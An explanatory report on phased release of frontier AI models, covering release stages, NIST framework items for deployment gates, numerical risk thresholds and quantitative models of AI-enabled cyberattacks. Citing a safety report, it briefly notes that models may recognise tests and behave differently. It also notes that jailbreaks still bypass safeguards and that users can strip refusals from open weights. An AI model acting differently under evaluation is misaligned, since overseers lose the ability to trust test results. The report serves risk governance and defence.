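# Phased release criteria and risk thresholds for frontier AI models

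## What a phased release is and how it lowers risk

In a phased release, also called a staged release, a developer opens a new AI model to one group of people after another and decides before each new group whether to continue. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. These models write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The skills that help a security engineer or a biologist can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and no developer can predict everything that millions of people will try.

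### How people reach a model, and what the developer can take back

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called its weights or parameters, and the software that runs it. Whether a release can be reversed depends mostly on who has that file.

When people use a model through an app or a website, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The same is true of an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without handing over the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that in all these cases the developer can update safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. The researcher Toby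 Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

An open-weight release, which publishes the model file itself, ends that control. Users can then run the model privately, copy it, retrain it and remove its refusals without the developer seeing. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users. But anyone who has saved or rehosted the file keeps it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, and the developer cannot make users install a corrected version.

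A developer can withdraw access to a model it hosts, but not to one whose weights it has published. Anthropic, for example, made its Mythos 5 model unavailable and later restored it for a set of US organisations, according to notices on the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. But withdrawing access does not retrieve answers that customers have already copied, or undo an attack.

### The usual stages

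A release stage is a period in which a defined group of people may use a model under defined conditions. The full sequence starts with the developer's own staff and ends with anyone who has a computer powerful enough to run the model.

| Release stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The developer's employees | All access |
| Outside testers | Independent evaluators, usually for a few weeks | All access |
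| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has checked and chosen for a purpose, such as securing software | All access, by ending each agreement |
| Limited preview | A wider set of selected customers, often without some functions | All access, with some disruption |
| General release | Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms | All access, but with many customers depending on it |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

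Few releases go through every stage in the table. Developers often merge vetted partners and limited preview into a single limited release, and many never publish weights at all. Others skip straight to the last stage, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek did with R1, releasing the weights on the day they announced the model. Stages can also be short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

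Access varies by function as well as by person. A developer can open a model for conversation while holding back fine-tuning, or the tools that let the model browse the web and run code. It can also offer the same model with two sets of safeguards, each at a different stage of release. Claude Fable 5.2, on general release, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations only, are the same underlying model, but Anthropic blocks or limits Fable's performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. The smallest groups often get the most access. Outside testers may need fine-tuning without filters, which a developer would be unlikely to offer the public, because they have to find out what the most dangerous users could do with the model.

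### Four terms, and a swimming pool

Suppose a town builds a swimming pool and opens it first to the local swimming club, then to schools, then to everyone.

- A **gate** is the decision point between two stages, with criteria written down beforehand: the day the manager goes through a checklist, drawn up before the pool opened, and decides whether the schools may come in.
- A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which release does not go ahead: the town will not open the pool to everyone if it expects more than one serious injury a year.
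- A **capability threshold** is a stated level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it: any pool deeper than 1.5 metres must have a lifeguard, whether or not a swimmer has ever got into trouble there.
- A **safeguard** is any measure that stops a capable model from causing harm: the lifeguard, or the rope across the deep end.

Developers can measure a model's capabilities more easily than they can forecast the harm it will cause, which depends on who uses it and how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that developers' published safety frameworks tie many actions to capability thresholds and typically contain no explicit numerical risk threshold.

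### How staging lowers risk

A phased release limits how many people can do harm while the model is new. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A general release to ten million people would reach about 100 such users. A preview for 2,000 people drawn from the same population would reach an average of 0.02, and vetting should lower that further. This protection weakens if people outside the approved group gain access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that approved users can share passwords, screens or the weights themselves. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

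Early users also run into problems that the developer's own tests missed. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group in June 2026, it wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). A small group tends to expose common faults but miss rare ones. In the illustration above, 2,000 unvetted users have only about a 2% chance of including even one would-be attacker. A preview without incidents is therefore weak evidence about deliberate misuse, which is why developers also pay people to attack their models.

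Finding a problem in one phase lowers risk only if the developer has time to fix it before giving more people access. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and planned to test and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, according to a company statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in April 2026. The company's update *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general access required highly robust protection against cyber misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Less than three months after the restricted preview, Anthropic made Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, generally available, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The delay gave Anthropic time to build safeguards that did not exist at the start, but its length is not evidence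 of how well they work.

Lastly, staging can give defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding holes in software, the people who maintain that software can use it to find and patch them before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic gave this as the purpose of early access in *Claude Project Glasswing*. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when it succeeds. Defenders must finish deploying their fixes before two other events: the public release, and the moment when capable adversaries get an adequate substitute by theft, by copying or from another developer. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. If both events are equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance of success is

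P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's illustrative baseline rates are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries a little over a year. At these rates, a three-month window succeeds about 42% of the time and a one-year window about 70%. Lengthening the window does little if the partners are slow to patch. With slow defenders and fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and no extension could raise that above one in nine.

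The formula also shows a drawback of restricting access. Well-funded attackers may get round the restriction sooner than a small hospital or a volunteer maintainer can, in which case it mainly delays defenders. Commey cautions that this alone does not justify release, because public access also helps the many opportunists who could not otherwise get access.

### What open weights remove

Publishing a model's weights ends the limit on exposure, the head start and the time for repair that a phased release provides. People still find problems, perhaps faster, because anyone can examine the model. But the developer can no longer fix the copies already in circulation, and attackers can study the same problems.

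Staging still works until the developer publishes the model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service for 11 days in July 2026 before publishing the weights, which left little time to learn from use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so according to Commey, many people who can download the weights cannot run the model. That slows the spread somewhat but does not give the developer back any control.

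The last check before releasing open weights therefore has to cover what users might later do to the model, as well as the model as it stands. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI imitated an attacker by training versions of the larger one for dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cyberattack. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions fell short of "High", the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. This result is reliable only if OpenAI's training was as effective as a real attacker's would be, and OpenAI cannot reverse the release if someone later finds a better method.

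### From GPT-2 to 2026

The standard early example is also a release of open weights. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published the model in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Each release was irreversible, but OpenAI started with the weakest version so that experience with it could inform the decision about stronger ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

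OpenAI used the nine months to monitor public forums and work with four research partners, who studied questions such as whether readers believe machine-written disinformation and whether software can detect it. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported some discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, and a few explicit plans, but no large-scale abuse. They warned that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities had rebuilt the model, and one group published its version. The episode is limited evidence that staging prevents harm, because a model too weak to do much damage would have produced the same results.

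Over the next few years, developers of large models mostly kept the weights private and sold access. Solaiman arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release is more a path along this gradient than a point on it. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be more closed. Staging by user group became prominent again in 2026, with the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

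### Is staging worth the trouble?

The forum post *Staged release* is sceptical. Written before that return, when its author saw no warning signs yet of dangerous capabilities, it argued that most new models barely advance the frontier and that such small advances don't need a gradual release. It also called staging "superfluous" for a developer that did everything else well, which would mean running tests that bring out any dangerous ability, keeping a safety margin in case they miss something, building defences that withstand jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), and monitoring requests and fine-tuning data. The post expressed doubt that any lab did all of this very well, and described staging as more important wherever risk assessment or misuse prevention was bad. It tentatively asked developers to first release frontier models without fine-tuning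 or powerful scaffolding (added software that lets a model work through long tasks), or to give fuller access only to users they trust or can watch closely.

Large jumps have since returned. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" on many tests over its previous frontier model and said it was withholding general release because of the large increase in capabilities. OpenAI cited a "step change" in explaining the phased release of GPT-5.6. This is weaker evidence because the US government had also asked for a limited preview. Companies may have their own reasons to advertise a leap, but Anthropic, at least, gave up ordinary sales of the model because of it. These jumps are consistent with the post, whose author expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

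The other half of the argument depends on developers doing the rest well, and the author's doubt about that still looks right. In February 2026 Anthropic warned, in a passage Zhang quotes, that ruling out the next level of dangerous capability "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, and that attacks on safeguards still succeed at a high rate despite progress. Staging is a sensible hedge when tests and safeguards are this unreliable. The sceptic's case holds for a minor update to a model already on general release, where a long preview mostly keeps useful improvements from customers.

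A phased release can give defenders a head start, which is useful even if the developer's safeguards are flawless. Existing software would still have vulnerabilities, and another developer may soon release a comparable model with weaker safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey cites this figure but warns that it comes from one evaluator and does not measure how soon any particular attacker gets access. If the gap is close to that size, defenders have months to use the head start.

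## What the NIST framework asks for before deployment

Before using a gate, a developer has to decide what evidence to require there. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards, published a general method for such decisions, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary and covers any AI system in any sector, from software that sorts job applications to a frontier model. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, and according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency consulted through three workshops and two public drafts.

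*Framing Risk*, the opening chapter of NIST's framework (2023), defines risk as a composite of an event's likelihood and the size of its consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model could have two harmful impacts. One is almost certain to harm ten people within a year. The other has a one in 1,000 chance of harming 10,000 people. Multiplying likelihood by magnitude gives an expected harm of about ten people for each, but NIST does not tell developers to multiply, and a developer may reasonably worry more about the second. NIST adds that failing to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

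NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** sets up the policies, roles and culture that the other three rely on.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** tests and tracks the risks that mapping has turned up.
- **Manage** decides what to do about them, including whether to deploy.

These functions contain 72 numbered subcategories. Organisations may choose which ones to apply, and the subcategories are not a checklist or necessarily a sequence. About a dozen directly concern release, and a developer preparing a release would encounter them in roughly the following order.

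### Map: what to write down before testing

Map 1.5 asks the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The town with the swimming pool did this when it set its limit at one serious injury a year. The timing matters because a company that sets its limit after seeing the test results can set it just above them.

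Under Map 5.1, the developer then records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified, good or bad. NIST suggests drawing on the expected use, past uses of AI in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. For a model that finds software vulnerabilities, one impact might be that maintainers patch their programs sooner, and another that a criminal group breaks into a hospital's computers. The break-in is much less likely when forty vetted companies have the model than when ten million customers do, so a phased release needs a separate estimate for each stage.

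By this point, NIST expects the developer to know enough for an "initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Because this decision can come before any testing, a developer might, for instance, rule out open weights and avoid months of tests. The decision is less reliable for a general-purpose model than for a single-purpose one, since customers will find uses that nobody listed.

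### Measure: what the tests have to cover

Measure 1.1 calls for developers to start with the most significant risks and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. For frontier models, the list of unmeasured risks may be more informative than the list of measured ones. It should include Anthropic's warning that it may soon be unable to rule out the next level of dangerous capability, and the possibility that a model behaved well because it recognised a test. If nobody documents these gaps, the people deciding whether to deploy the model may mistake a missing result for evidence of safety.

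In Measure 1.3, NIST asks companies to regularly involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors" in assessments. A company can therefore satisfy the item using colleagues from another team. NIST says elsewhere that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders for release decisions that would give many more people access to a model.

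Measure 2.3 calls for the developer to demonstrate the system's performance in conditions similar to deployment. In a phased release, those conditions change at every gate. If the next group will get tools for browsing the web and running code, testing the model in a plain chat window is not enough. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer has to test how fine-tuning affects its refusals. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

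Measure 2.6 comes closest to a release criterion. Before deployment, the developer demonstrates that the system is safe, that its residual risk does not exceed the risk tolerance, and that it "can fail safely". One way to check the last point for a hosted model is to switch off the misuse classifier, the separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the model keeps answering, the system does not fail safely.

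Comparing residual risk with tolerance is difficult, partly because NIST defines residual risk in two ways. *Framing Risk* defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, while the Core defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Adding the risks together can change the outcome. Suppose a developer tolerates one serious incident a year and has found five separate risks, each of which would cause 0.4 incidents a year after safeguards. Each risk is within the limit on its own, but together they would cause two incidents a year. A developer should therefore say in its tolerance statement whether the limit applies to each risk or to the total.

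### Manage: whether to proceed, and how to stop

The main decision is in Manage 1.1, where the organisation judges whether the system serves its purpose and whether to go ahead with developing or deploying it. These questions are separate because a model that does its job very well may still be too dangerous to release, and harmlessness alone doesn't make a model worth releasing.

The next items deal with the risks that remain on the list. Under Manage 1.2 the developer ranks them by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. Under Manage 1.3 it plans a response to each high-priority risk, and NIST names four options:

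- Mitigating the risk, for example by adding a misuse classifier.
- Avoiding it, by holding back a function or a whole group of users.
- Transferring it, say to an insurer. This changes who pays for the harm but does nothing for the victims.
- Accepting it.

Manage 1.4 calls for a record of the residual risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users. This suits product faults better than misuse, which can harm people outside both groups, such as patients in a hospital that someone uses a model to attack. Because NIST's general definition of harm includes harm to society at large, a frontier developer should extend the record to cover people outside these groups.

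Two further items concern what happens after release but require preparation beforehand. Manage 2.4 calls for working mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer deactivate the model, and should knowingly accept this at the last gate. Manage 4.1 covers the monitoring plan, including user feedback, incident response, recovery and decommissioning. A separate NIST report, NIST AI 800-4, covers monitoring after deployment.

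The table below lists these items as questions to answer at a release gate. NIST does not prescribe the documents in the last column, and a small developer could combine several of them.

| NIST item | Question at the gate | Document that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | How much risk are we ready to bear, per risk and in total? | Risk tolerance statement, dated before the tests |
| Map 5.1 | What good and what harm could the next group of users do, and how likely is each? | Impact register with an estimate for each stage |
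| Go/no-go after Map | Is this stage worth preparing for at all? | Short decision memo |
| Measure 1.1 | Which risks have we not measured, and why not? | List of unmeasured risks |
| Measure 1.3 | Who checked the results without having built the model? | Assessors' report, with their access and any conflicts of interest |
| Measure 2.3 | Did we test the version, tools and safeguards that the next group will get? | Test report with the exact configuration |
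| Measure 2.6 | Is the residual risk within our tolerance, and does the system fail safely? | Residual risk assessment and results of failure tests |
| Manage 1.1 | Does the model do its job, and should we proceed? | Gate decision, with reasons |
| Manage 1.2 and 1.3 | What are we doing about each serious risk? | Treatment plan with a named owner for each risk |
| Manage 1.4 | What risks are we leaving to customers, users and outsiders? | Statement of residual risks |
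| Manage 2.4 | Who can switch the model off, and have they practised? | Shutdown and rollback procedure, with a record of drills |
| Manage 4.1 | How will we notice trouble, and what will we do then? | Monitoring and incident response plan |

### What the framework leaves open

NIST does not supply the most important number in the table, the level of acceptable risk. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because what is acceptable depends heavily on the context and the use. Where no law or professional guideline sets a limit, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST gives no test of what is reasonable. Two developers could therefore run the same tests on equally dangerous models and make opposite decisions about release, and both would have followed the framework.

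Letting each company set its own risk tolerance is sensible in a framework that has to cover every kind of AI, but it works less well for frontier models. The worst harms, such as a biological attack, are much the same whichever company's model contributed, and they fall largely on people who had no say in how much risk the company would tolerate.

NIST does not divide deployment into stages either. Manage 1.1 reads as a single determination about a single system. A developer can still apply the framework to a phased release by going through the table once per gate, because NIST wants organisations to repeat the functions as contexts, capabilities and risks change, and a new group of users is a change of context. The framework does not specify how long a stage should last, or how much good experience with one group justifies admitting the next.

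NIST limits the developer's discretion in one place. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", the developer should safely stop both building and deploying it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". So the developer could not keep training the model in-house.

How often the instruction to stop applies depends on when a catastrophic risk counts as present. On a strict reading, the risk is present as soon as a model could seriously help with a catastrophic attack, whatever its safeguards. On a looser reading, it is present only if the danger remains unacceptable with the safeguards working. The closing words about sufficient management favour the looser reading, since they let work resume while the model still has the dangerous ability. But because the framework is voluntary, the developer decides what counts as sufficient. The instruction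 is still useful as a demand that a company say in advance which findings would make it stop.

### Deciding to deploy when the danger is misuse

NIST began to add detail for powerful general-purpose models in separate guidelines, NIST AI 800-1. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then NIST's unit for advanced AI, published the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. Like the framework, the guidelines are voluntary, but they are narrower. They cover people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance by building weapons or attacking computer networks, but not accidents. A "dual-use" model is one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition disregards safeguards, so a model that refuses dangerous requests still counts.

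NIST wants developers to prepare much of the release decision before training. The developer forecasts the new model's abilities from similar models already in use, and lists who might misuse them and how. It estimates the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. For each worrying ability, it then works out which safeguards it would need and how it will decide whether to deploy the model.

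Once the model exists, the developer decides whether to deploy it in three steps. It first puts in place safeguards proportionate to the misuse risk, and gathers evidence that they work before relying on them. The evidence can come from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, or from how the same safeguards have performed on similar models. Next, the developer assesses the risk that remains in each planned deployment, taking into account how many people will get access and how much access they will have. If it cannot manage that risk adequately, it considers changing or delaying the deployment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests adding safeguards, taking more time to estimate the risk better, or choosing a more limited deployment.

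The draft also recommends considering a margin of safety, a buffer between the developer's estimate of risk and the risk that may arise in the real world. The two can differ because attackers keep learning after release and have more time than a test team. The institute advises a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Suppose a developer tolerates a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack enabled by its model, estimates the chance at 0.7% for a general release, and adds a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The total of 1.2% is over the limit. A limited release with an estimate of 0.2% would pass with the same margin. People dispute whether such a number should decide a release.

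The draft goes further than the 2023 framework on staged release, which it lists as an example of how to reduce risk. A developer can offer a model through an API before publishing the weights, or start with a limited audience and widen it gradually. As an example of the second approach, the draft suggests working with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs before the model is widely available, which is close to what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview 15 months later. Restricted releases also depend on preventing theft, since choosing partners carefully achieves little if someone can steal the weights. Under the draft, a developer that relies on secrecy to prevent misuse should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

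All of this is advice, and three of the four recommendations on the final deployment decision begin with the word "Consider". The developer is supposed to record why it judged the risk to be within its tolerance, but here too it sets that tolerance itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (March 2025) listed risk thresholds first among five changes it wanted. The AISI draft also calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate under real conditions. If so, a developer cannot match safeguards to risk very precisely and has to rely on a margin of safety to compensate.

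For dangers other than deliberate misuse, the draft refers developers to the framework and its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1. The profile, released in July 2024, helps organisations identify risks peculiar to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. At a release gate, it is most useful alongside the Map items, to check that the impact register covers more than weapons and hacking.

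### Where the documents stand in late 2026

NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the first draft, of July 2024, drew comments from more than 70 experts. The comment period on the second draft closed in March 2025. On 2 March 2026, NIST still included the second draft in its list of current drafts, but the list also includes the superseded first draft, so it is only a rough guide. Developers can use the text as advice, but not as a settled standard.

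In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. According to NIST's website, a revised version is in progress, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. These deletions would affect items on workforce diversity and perhaps the one on environmental impact, but none of those in the table above. NIST could change more than the White House asked.

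In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a version of the framework tailored to critical infrastructure. On 24 November it opened a draft on measuring uplift for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the amount by which a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where NIST used to write "AI". Better measurements of uplift would give developers more reliable likelihood estimates to enter under Map 5.1.

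## Setting a risk threshold as a number

NIST tells developers to decide how much risk they will accept, but not how to express it, and developers' safety frameworks seldom give a number. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many limits for cyber risk rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which two people can read differently. The 2025 framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Those figures define severity, but a risk threshold also needs a likelihood.

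### Three forms of threshold

The simplest numerical threshold caps the probability of an event of a given severity, usually over a year. *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024), a submission to NIST from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, gives an example in which a developer would promise not to deploy a model in any way that carries more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. The example doesn't specify a period, so a developer that used the full allowance every year could reach a cumulative chance of about 1% over a decade. This kind of cap also treats 1,001 deaths the same as a million, and it doesn't cover an attack that kills 900 people.

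A limit on expected harm, such as "at most two expected deaths a year", avoids the cut-off. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a common unit lets a company compare cyber risks with biological ones and spend its safety budget consistently. The drawback is that a rare disaster can count the same as a near-certain small harm, even though many people fear the disaster more.

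A risk threshold can be a curve that permits accidents less often the more people they kill. Safety engineers draw it on an F/N diagram, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many. For example, a regulator might allow accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and accidents with 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years. The permitted frequency then falls in proportion to the rise in deaths. A regulator that especially fears disasters could make the curve steeper and allow the larger accident only once in ten million years. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators who set limits on deaths mostly use several pairs of numbers like these rather than one.

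Whatever its form, the number means little until the developer says which harms count and over what period. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 the regulator replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. Applying the old figure to the total would have made the rule three times stricter. A threshold that covers only harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it could miss a biological attack, because a group using a model to develop the weapon may need several years.

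### How aviation and nuclear regulators set theirs

Regulators in older industries have used numerical risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, collected examples in their paper.

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
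| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

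A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly the American limit would average one such failure a century. The British nuclear rule has two figures, and an operator whose risk falls between them has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Some regulators based their figures on risks people already accept, such as driving. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. Shipping regulators weighed costs against benefits systematically, but few others did. Most seem to have copied other industries or countries, which may be why so many settled on a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for any individual.

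Regulators agree much less about disasters. The yearly probability they accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. MIRI suggests that AI developers could base their thresholds on those of other high-stakes industries, but its own example of a one in 1,000 chance would be lax by comparison. For a deployment that lasts a year, that is ten times the level that is unacceptable under the British rules for dangerous substances.

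Aviation also has far better data than frontier AI. Shipping regulators took their benchmark for weighing risk against benefit from aviation, partly because its statistics were good. Frontier AI has few past incidents to count, so developers have to model how harm might occur and ask experts to estimate the inputs.

### A worked example

A very simple risk model, with illustrative numbers, shows what a developer needs to know. Suppose a developer decides that its AI model may add at most 0.001 attacks a year that each kill at least 1,000 people, or one such attack every 1,000 years.

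Groups around the world make 20 serious attempts a year. Without the model, 0.01% of attempts succeed, which gives 20 × 0.0001 = 0.002 attacks a year. With the model, 0.05% succeed, which gives 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. A general release therefore adds 0.008 attacks a year, eight times the limit of 0.001. To meet the limit, safeguards must remove 0.007 attacks a year, or 87.5% of the added risk.

Now suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The model adds an expected 0.04 attacks a year, and safeguards must remove 97.5% of that added risk. The model is as capable as before, so testing its abilities would not reveal the change in risk. The developer also needs intelligence about attackers, and governments hold much of that.

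A limited release changes the result far more. If it reaches only 1% of would-be attackers, the original 0.008 falls to 0.00008, which is within the limit even without safeguards. The developer can also calculate how much leakage the limit allows. The release stays within the limit until one in eight would-be attackers has access, or one in 40 if there are 100 attempts a year. This assumes that the attackers who get access are typical. An intelligence service that steals the model would add much more risk than an amateur who borrows a password.

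The example also assumes a constant number of attempts. If a general release led more people to try and doubled the attempts to 40, the model would add 0.018 attacks a year, and safeguards would have to remove about 94% of those.

### Applying the method to real attacks

The full calculation has four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per successful attack

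The developer works this out with and without the model and takes the difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The project, led by SaferAI, measured harm as yearly economic losses in dollars.

They first defined each scenario as a combination of attacker, target and method. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining a first foothold, moving through a network and stealing data. They treated every step as necessary, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the one before. Modest help with each step can therefore raise the overall chance substantially. In a hypothetical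 attack with five steps, a 50% chance of success at each step gives about a 3% chance overall. Raising each step to 60% makes the attack two and a half times as likely to succeed. Errors multiply in the same way, so overestimating the chance at each of five steps by 60% inflates the overall estimate about tenfold.

The team based the baseline without AI on past incident data, much of it two or three years old, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. Nine of the 43 experts invited then estimated how AI would change each factor in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They considered AI systems that could solve progressively harder tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each level of ability, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, then discussed their reasons and revised their answers.

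A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total each time. The result is a spread of possible losses rather than a single figure.

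In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. No single factor drove the results in every scenario, so a developer that looked only at the chance of success would miss part of the risk. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded extreme losses and lowered the average.

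The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published so that experts could see precisely where they disagree.

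A developer at a release gate would also have to extend Murray and colleagues' risk model to estimate how many attackers would gain access at the next stage and how many of them the safeguards would stop. The researchers assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified an open-weight model. The results therefore describe the risk before any safeguard or access limit takes effect.

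### The Bayesian-network approach

Murray and colleagues connect their factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that developers use such networks to monitor how close a model is to a risk threshold.

A simple network for phishing might have two variables: whether an email is convincing and whether an employee opens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all phishing emails are convincing, and that employees open 30% of the convincing ones and 5% of the others. The chance that an employee opens a phishing email is then 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 17.5%. If an AI model makes 90% of the emails convincing, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 27.5%. An investigator can also use the network to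 work backwards from an incident to its likely causes. If an employee opened a phishing email in the case with the AI model, the chance that the email was convincing is 0.27 ÷ 0.275, or about 98%.

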